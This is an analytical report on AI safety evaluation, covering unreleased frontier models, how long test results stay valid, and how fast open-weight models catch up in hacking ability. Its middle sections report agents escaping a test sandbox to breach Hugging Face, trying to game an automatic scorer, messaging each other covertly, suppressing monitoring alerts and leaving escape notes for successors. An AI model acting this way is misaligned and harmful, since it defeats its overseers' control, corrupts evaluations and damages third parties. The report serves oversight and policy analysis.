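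Prices in 2026 partly support his view. Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan didn't include Fable 5 in July, but by November any paying subscriber could use Fable 5.2. Open-weight models also limit what companies can charge for work that a cheaper model does equally well.

Ord was most concerned about companies and governments spending enormous amounts on their own use of a model. For example, the tokens OpenAI used in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost as much at Fable 5.2's prices as about 260,000 monthly subscriptions at $20. But Ord also saw such expensive results as a preview of what the same money might buy a year or more later. On that view, people with small budgets would still get better models every year, but later than those who can pay for the longest runs.

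## What does testing a public model reveal about the strongest unreleased ones?

Testing a public model shows only the minimum that its developer can build. If Claude Fable 5.2 fails a task, a stronger unreleased model at Anthropic may still succeed. The test reveals even less about whether unreleased models are safe, because they may behave differently and companies often run them with fewer safeguards.

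### A minimum but no maximum

Suppose a hosted model scores S on a test, the same weights would score W without filters, and the developer's best model of any kind would score B. Then, as a rule,

S ≤ W ≤ B.

Outsiders usually measure only the public model with its filters on. Filters can lower a capability score but rarely raise it, and the developer's best model can't score below the unfiltered public model, because the public model is one of the developer's own. If the filtered public model scores 20%, the developer's best model could score 20% or 90%.

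Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its restricted release on 7 April 2026. Someone who tested every public model in March, including Opus 4.6, would have found none that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The results would have been accurate for those models but would have badly understated what AI could do that month.

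A tester could guess at the frontier by adding a margin, estimated from the figures in earlier sections, to a public model's score. For recent models, companies seem to have reached a given level two to five months before the public got access to it. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is a gap of about 2.5 to 6 points, or the ability to complete tasks 1.4 to 2.4 times as long. But this margin is an average, so it can't predict a sudden jump like the one in hacking, and it leaves out models whose abilities never reach the public.

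### Why good behavior doesn't carry over

Stronger models can usually do what weaker ones can, so testing a public model's capabilities gives at least a minimum for stronger unreleased models. But good behavior in a public model doesn't guarantee equally good behavior in the next one, because new training can change how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Two versions of one model saved at different points in training can therefore behave differently.

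Outsiders may learn little about how an unreleased model behaves, even when its abilities are publicized. The unreleased OpenAI model that made headlines in May for its mathematics is an example. In July, about two months after those headlines, OpenAI disclosed that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model from internal use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident.

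### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, in an environment it believed was isolated. Some of the models, running as agents, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol became public on 9 July, while the tests were under way. The other, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was never public. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described it as a "pre-release model", but a week later explained that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. A rule requiring testing only before release would never have applied to it.

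The unreleased model caused most of the damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an inquiry by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to Sol, the public model. That share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started and how long they ran, so it doesn't mean that Sol was 19 times less likely to misbehave.

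Still, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the two models were comparable in scale, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that they did so more and more often during the run. This is a plausible cause of the difference, though OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the main one.

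Sol's public version was also much better protected than the one in the tests. OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs without these protections and 0.01% of runs with them. Someone who tests the protected version 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack. The tester could honestly report that the public service looked safe, but would have learned almost nothing about how the same model behaves in OpenAI's laboratory.

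### What outsiders could have known

The breach grew out of behavior that had begun two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for help | Nothing |
| Late May | A team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage without realising how much the agents have been communicating | Nothing |
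| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI does not know that its agents are responsible | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | The attacker's identity is still secret |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed stronger model took part |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | Most of the detail above |

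No test of a public model could have revealed the breach before 16 July. Even OpenAI misunderstood its position when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents were after the solutions. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get past.

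OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents also had far more computing time than OpenAI's customers can get. An ordinary safety test with easier tasks and a short time limit could therefore miss this behavior even in the same model.

OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

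### Why a test before release comes too late

A test before release can protect customers, but it can't prevent harm during training or while employees are already using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Someone who receives only the finished model can't see whether staff act on warnings. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of evaluation, but the missed signs from late May support it.

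A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Records of ordinary internal use help because they show how the model behaved outside tests.

Unreleased models could also cause harm that is less visible than a cyberattack. Employees often work with versions that have no refusal training, so a malicious employee or an intruder could use one to plan an attack. A model that writes research code could also quietly distort experiments or weaken the safety training of its successor. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. The notes make the concern less hypothetical, though nobody has shown that a model has sabotaged its successor.

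METR has studied such risks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which copies pursue their own goals without permission. This doesn't mean that the models could keep such a deployment running against determined staff.

Theft is another danger. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign government would most want to steal a model as soon as its training ended, since a later theft would give it less of an advantage. A test done at release, months later, can't protect the model before then.

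### Testing and monitoring before internal use

Companies could test a model before their employees rely on it. This would reveal dangerous skills much earlier than testing at release, and it would cover models that never become products. But the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so the tests have to be safe too. OpenAI had turned off filters to find out how well its models could hack, but it could still have monitored the agents and stopped them when they left the assigned task.

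For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For models like Astra, the rule also covers all other use with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. These are real changes, but OpenAI wrote the rules and checks its own compliance.

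Monitoring can also fail. According to the California attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI itself reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has also tested the monitoring system.

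### Published risk reports

Anthropic's August risk report told the public that the unreleased Model 2 exists, how employees use it and how dangerous the company thinks it is. The report also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. Readers couldn't have learned any of this from a test of Anthropic's public models.

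The developer chooses and judges the evidence in its own report, so an outside review helps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's February report using five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers could therefore check the argument against evidence that ordinary readers didn't have. But a report describes a company on one date, and the company may have a stronger internal model a month later.

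### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can follow its models through training and ask why staff made particular decisions. In September, Anthropic and then Altman promised to give outsiders access similar to what employees have, but the two programmes that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Host | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assess risks across the company | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
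| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow access, and Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff spend four months examining whether models undermine controls | Substantive talks only with approved employees unless OpenAI is told |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Access centres on that one run |
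| Transluce | OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing alignment tests | Covers tests made after the first stage of training |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses the internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can only require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

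OpenAI's evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but their access is limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also thinks only two of the four evaluator groups can really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

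The limits on interviews matter because an employee may know about a warning that never reached an official record. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without the company's approval.

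Both programmes were still at an early stage in December. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI's agreements date from 16 November. If Apollo started then, its four months will end in March 2027.

### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all mention internal use. Only SB 53 was in force when Transformer compared them in July 2026. It requires developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from internal use and to review their protections before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. The largest developers must also send a risk assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

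The public never sees those assessments, because legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after companies objected. One adviser reviews them for the state, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe. California can therefore learn that a company has an unreleased model, but the assessment doesn't give the state grounds to order the company to stop using that model.

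The New York law has nearly identical wording on internal use and takes effect in 2027, when a state department will gain the power to write more detailed rules. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but they won't assess the quality of the plan.

The European Union's AI Act covers risks from developing the most powerful general-purpose models as well as from selling them. Companies can help show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, so it is unclear how far those duties apply to a prototype like Internal Model 1 that its developer never intended to sell.

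Even a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face may not have triggered the American reporting rules. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks it didn't meet the definition of a reportable incident in any of the three state laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older public nuisance and unfair competition laws instead. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responds that he has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A lawsuit could force the company to change its practices, but only after the harm has occurred.

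### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that outsiders could expose trade secrets or information useful to attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reasonably suggests letting evaluators see the sensitive material and publish their conclusions without it. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, so it matters that they can describe what they weren't allowed to see or publish. METR did so after the Hugging Face inquiry and reported that, with exceptions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

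Access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or deceive. Anthropic gives METR's staff company hardware and office space, and OpenAI's programme uses a secure site on its premises. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Evaluators can answer many questions without the weights, by reading monitoring records or asking staff to run a test.

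The direct cost looks small. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face inquiry. That is less than a tenth of what the tokens in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would have cost at Fable 5.2's prices. Research delays may cost a company much more, as OpenAI found when it tightened its controls after the breach.

Independence is harder to secure, because the companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR took no payment for the inquiry and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this pressure.

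There is also too much material for a few people to read. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He is probably right about a full audit, but smaller teams can still find important things. In six days at OpenAI, three researchers corrected the company's first account of the attack's motive. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and OpenAI excluded its safeguards and planned fixes from their inquiry.

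## How long does a safety evaluation of a deployed model stay valid?

A safety evaluation has no fixed lifetime. If the model is hosted, the result may stop applying as soon as the developer changes the service. Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, but people can later make the model more capable with better software, more computing time or further training. A model that was too weak to be dangerous when tested can therefore become dangerous without a new release.

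### What a test result applies to

An evaluator tests a model's weights together with the system that runs them. Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its files, runs its commands and returns the results. The outcome also depends on the model's tools and token limit, the developer's standing instructions and the safeguards. OpenAI found that such factors can greatly affect the outcome when it compared its models with and without ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

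A claim that a model is safe from misuse usually rests either on the model being unable to do the dangerous thing or on safeguards that stop users from getting it to. The first kind of claim fails when somebody gets more out of the model than the evaluator did. The second fails when somebody finds a way around the filters or the developer loosens them. In cybersecurity, the claim for Claude Fable 5.1 rests on its safeguards, but a claim for an open-weight model has to rest on its lack of capability, because users can remove the safeguards.

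### More computing time

Researchers at the UK's AISI ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to measure how much of a model's capability an evaluation can miss when it limits tokens (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

They raised the token limits well above the usual level, let each model summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and allowed repeated attempts at an answer. The table shows the average gain for six models from the usual limit to the new one.

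| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

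The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks barely changed because evaluators already give models generous token limits on these tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* started from a limit of 1 million tokens instead and found that raising it to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

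Extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Hackers can get this kind of feedback by running an attack and seeing whether it works.

In hacking, the extra attempts are also cheap. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. When the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

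AISI also calculated time horizons for hacking, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models at the current frontier, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. But newer models seem to gain more from extra tokens, so a correction based on older models may be too small.

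### Better software and new tools

A stronger model can also write software that makes an older one more capable. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked several strong models to improve a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The small model answered questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each strong model saw 195 examples with answers, then wrote and revised its software. The researchers then ran the small model with this software on the full test of 3,900 questions, without further help from the strong model.

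The best software written by a strong model raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and every strong model tested produced some improvement. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, handling each type of question separately and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the software used rules that gave away the answers, so that part of the gain wouldn't carry over to real work. Still, the strong models wrote better software when they had more time to reason, which suggests that future models could write software that gets better results from today's weights.

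Someone with access to a stronger model could often use it directly. But a hosted model that refuses to plan an attack might still write general-purpose agent software, which its user could then connect to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on tools, prompts, agent software and fine-tuning. For most techniques, it estimated that a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The fine-tuning cost about 0.1% as much as the original training. These models are now very old, so the numbers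 are a poor guide to current ones, but the difference in cost explains why many more people can improve a model than can train one.

### Further training

Fine-tuning can elicit capabilities or create them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at things it could already do, and creation as extending what it can do at all. It is elicitation, for example, when a model that wrote a working exploit once in 200 attempts writes one once in five after fine-tuning.

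An evaluator can estimate the effect of elicitation by fine-tuning the model on a modest set of relevant examples and testing it again. New skills are harder to anticipate because they depend on data and methods that may not exist yet. Mercor's results with fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks suggest that a large dataset isn't necessary, but they don't show whether the model already had the skill.

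### How a safe result becomes a dangerous one

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it succeeds 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This threshold is invented, but the measurements below come from AISI's tests of the recent model above.

| Test of the same weights | Time horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens per task | 40 minutes | Safe, at a third of the threshold |
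| 50 million tokens per task | 4 hours | Dangerous, at twice the threshold |

A safety margin is meant to prevent this reversal. If later elicitation could multiply the horizon by *g*, the regulator should act when the measured horizon reaches T/*g*, where T is the threshold. Here T is 120 minutes and *g* is 6, so the regulator should act at 20 minutes, and the first test would have triggered action.

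This assumes that the regulator could have known *g* from earlier models. With the sevenfold gain at the current frontier, the line would be about 17 minutes. If better agent software also doubled the horizon and the two gains multiplied, a sixfold gain from tokens would become twelvefold and the line would fall to 10 minutes. The gains may not multiply fully, because extra tokens add less when the software already saves steps.

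Much of this gain was available from the start, since a 50-million-token run costs about $10. The first test was already too small when it was done, rather than becoming outdated later. Evaluators should test with as many tokens as a plausible attacker can afford and reserve the margin for improvements they can't test yet.

The same numbers give a rough expiry date. Twenty times as many tokens made the horizon six times as long, so the horizon grew roughly in proportion to tokens<sup>0.6</sup> (log 6 ÷ log 20). If the price of running the model halves every *H* months and an attacker's budget stays the same, the model reaches the threshold after about

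*H* × log<sub>2</sub>(T/*h*) ÷ 0.6 months.

If prices halve every six months, a model with a one-hour horizon at today's affordable limit would reach two hours in about 10 months. A model with a 20-minute horizon would take about 26 months to reach two hours. These dates are illustrative, because the halving time is an assumption and the exponent comes from two measurements of one model. New agent software or fine-tuning would bring the dates forward, while a limit to what extra tokens can achieve would delay them or prevent the models from ever reaching two hours.

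OpenAI applied a margin of this kind to Astra before releasing it. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking skills. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have tightened them 25 days later.

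### Hosted models are easier to fix than to retest

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a bad evaluation result by adding a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or by withdrawing the model. It can also retest the exact version that customers use.

Outsiders have more trouble repeating a test. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) shows how far results can differ between versions of a hosted model. On one test of recognising primes, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A change in how the models answered could explain this without any change in mathematical skill, but either way the March scores were a poor guide to the June versions. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

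A safety evaluation may become outdated even if the model's version number stays the same, because the hidden instructions, filters and other software around the model can change. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let researchers select an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and guarantee that they haven't changed. They knew of no provider that did all of this. Until one does, outside testers can record the date and approximate version so readers know when not to rely on the result.

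An update can also make a model worse at some tasks while improving its average score. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Those tests measured capability, but refusals could plausibly regress in the same way, so a good result for one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

### Open-weight models need a tougher first test

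Researchers can repeat a test of an open-weight model years later if they keep a copy of the weights and run it the same way. That includes using the same compression, since hosting companies often round the weights to save memory. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its customers. It warned that tests of hosted copies might give different results, especially for safeguards.

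CAISI's results also show that a model's refusal rate on one set of requests can be a poor guide to how it handles others. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose.

Those tests left the model's refusal training in place. CAISI did not test a version modified by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The results help estimate what a casual user might get by typing a request, but they are of little use for estimating what someone could get by downloading a modified copy.

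A better test would start by removing the model's refusals. The evaluator would then fine-tune the model on relevant examples, give it good agent software and a large token budget, and compare the result with a threshold that includes a margin. The test has to happen before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For the same reason, the margin should be larger than for a hosted model.

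A safety test of an open-weight model mainly has to account for the improvements attackers could make before people can download a much stronger model with equally weak safeguards. After that, attackers have little reason to keep improving the old one. At the recent pace of releases, the stronger model could arrive in a year or two. If stronger open-weight models stopped coming out, the old model would stay attractive for longer and the test would have to allow for more improvement.

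Later tests are still useful even though they can't lead to a recall. They can warn defenders, help hosting companies decide whether to keep offering the model, and improve the margin for the next release. Companies that adapt an open-weight model for their own products also need to retest it. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

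### When should somebody test again?

A sensible retesting policy would be based on changes in the whole system as well as time elapsed. The table compares such a policy with the rules in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with Californian and European law. The framework's rules for updating reports apply to OpenAI's models that are subject to the EU's AI Act.

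| Event | What to test again | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Capabilities and safeguards | Update the model's safety report if its capabilities change enough to undermine the earlier conclusion |
| The model gets new tools or a new product | Capabilities with those tools | Update the report if the risk rises enough to do the same |
| A serious incident occurs | The part that failed | Possible grounds for an update |
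| The developer changes a filter or instructions | Safeguards | No specific rule |
| Outside agent software improves or tokens get much cheaper | Capabilities with the new software or budget | No specific rule |
| Six months pass | A short standard set | Decide whether the report needs an update |

OpenAI has a general rule that could cover the two rows without a specific rule. It promises to reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. But somebody has to notice the change first, and better agent software can appear anywhere. The framework also allows, but does not require, lighter tests when a model's risk may have changed.

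The six-monthly check only requires OpenAI to decide whether to update the report, which doesn't necessarily involve a new test. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. But it may be hard to know that capabilities haven't changed without testing them, and a forthcoming model doesn't make the old one safer if customers can still use it.

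OpenAI's approach to elicitation is sound. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, adds safety margins, and may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. That is close to an expiry date, but the record would be more useful if it gave numbers. For example, a developer could state that a result applies to one version of the weights, with specified tools and filters and up to 50 million tokens per task, and expires after 12 months or when a listed event occurs.

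An evaluation record should also identify the agent software, how the model was compressed, the number of attempts and the standing instructions. Without these details, a second evaluator who gets a higher score can't tell whether the model improved or the first test underestimated it.

Other commitments cover parts of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a safety case should make it easier to see which assumption a later change has broken. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates its conclusions cover. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes continual testing of the company's misuse safeguards,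 which are the part of a hosted system most likely to change.

Developers say less about improvements that outsiders might make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 25% for explaining how it accounts for such improvements. That developer prepares its test models to reflect the tools and agent software that attackers could use now. This is reasonable for a hosted model that the developer will test again, but it isn't enough for weights that people may still be improving two years later.

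In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, the separate document that sets the company's danger thresholds.

### The case against constant retesting

Computing costs are a weak objection to repeating hacking tests often. AISI's narrow set has 71 tasks, and running each five times at about $10 a run costs roughly $3,600. A laboratory could do this every week for less than $200,000 a year. Other tests cost far more, particularly those that need specialists to work with a model for days or read long records of what it did. Success in AISI's tests also rose by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, so measuring the last few points of capability quickly becomes expensive.

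Skilled evaluators are probably scarcer than money, and working on an old model takes their time away from new ones, which are usually more capable and less well understood. Developers also have to pay for other protections, such as monitoring, which may catch a problem that another round of tests would miss. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly reports danger 2% of the time, running it every week gives a 65% chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.98<sup>52</sup>). If developers had to run a full evaluation before every change to a filter, they would take longer to fix known weaknesses.

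These are good arguments against repeating every test after every change, but they don't justify testing only once. Developers can run cheap automated tests often and save expensive ones for major changes or worrying results. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a similar plan at OpenAI, with inexpensive "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent "Deep Dives". Developers could release an urgent filter fix after a short test and run a fuller one later.

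Automation should make the frequent tests better. In October Anthropic said it had built an internal system that was at least as good at finding ways round its biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic judged this itself, and the result covers only one kind of safeguard. AISI is trying to use small-budget runs to predict how a model would perform with a much larger budget. If that works, evaluators could save the large-budget runs for models whose predicted scores come close to a threshold.

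## When a closed model becomes dangerous, how soon will an open-weight model follow?

If past lags in cybersecurity hold, an open-weight model will match a dangerous closed model about four to ten months later. It may match a single dangerous skill much sooner. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far, because we can measure the lag from the date Anthropic announced that the model was too good at hacking for a public release. About ten weeks later, one open-weight model came close to it at finding software flaws. Less than five months after the announcement, another built complete attacks about as often as Mythos Preview did.

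### The lag as preparation time

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can choose who uses it, watch for misuse and ban customers. Selected defenders can meanwhile use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Most of the developers' controls stop working once an open-weight model catches up, so AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

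If a closed model crosses a danger threshold on date T and open-weight models trail by L months, defenders have until about

T + L.

For Mythos Preview, T is 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic offered it to selected organisations. The lags in the table come from AISI, which measured 4 months on narrow tasks and 7 months on long attacks in 2026, and up to 10 months in 2025.

| Lag | Expected date of an open-weight match | Nearest event |
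|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights around 28 August |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November |
| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | Still in the future in early December |

Defenders should plan for the short end of this range. If actual lags are spread evenly around the average, a defender who plans for the average will be too late half the time.

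They also can't use the whole window. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, 185 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but most of the roughly 40 selected organisations had it for only the last 143 of those days. A hospital or a volunteer software project outside that group had to wait for somebody else to find a flaw, write a fix and deliver it.

Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study of 13 large American firms that had the model. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms from other countries. The second comparison is probably fairer because the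 firms are more alike, though Anthropic still chose who got access.

### Anthropic's forecast was too slow

On 7 April 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers in 6 to 18 months, which means between 7 October 2026 and 7 October 2027. He was talking about AI companies in general, so a closed model would count as well as an open-weight one.

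OpenAI reached this level before the earliest of these dates. Axios' article mentioned that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index within three weeks, and GPT-6 Astra, released 149 days after the forecast, passed it.

For open-weight models, the answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | First open-weight model near Mythos Preview's level | Time since 7 April |
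|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | GLM-5.2, in mid-June | About 10 weeks |
| Complete attacks on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3, in late August | About 143 days |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | None by mid-October | More than 6 months |

The first row is based on tests by the security firm Semgrep and reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, these put GLM-5.2 "roughly in the same range" as Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The second row is based on Anthropic's own tests. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

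It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro closed the remaining gap in November. Epoch's researchers thought its early test results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot scaled down the model's offensive abilities before releasing it. Both could be true if those abilities were strong enough before Moonshot reduced them.

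### Why the estimate can fail

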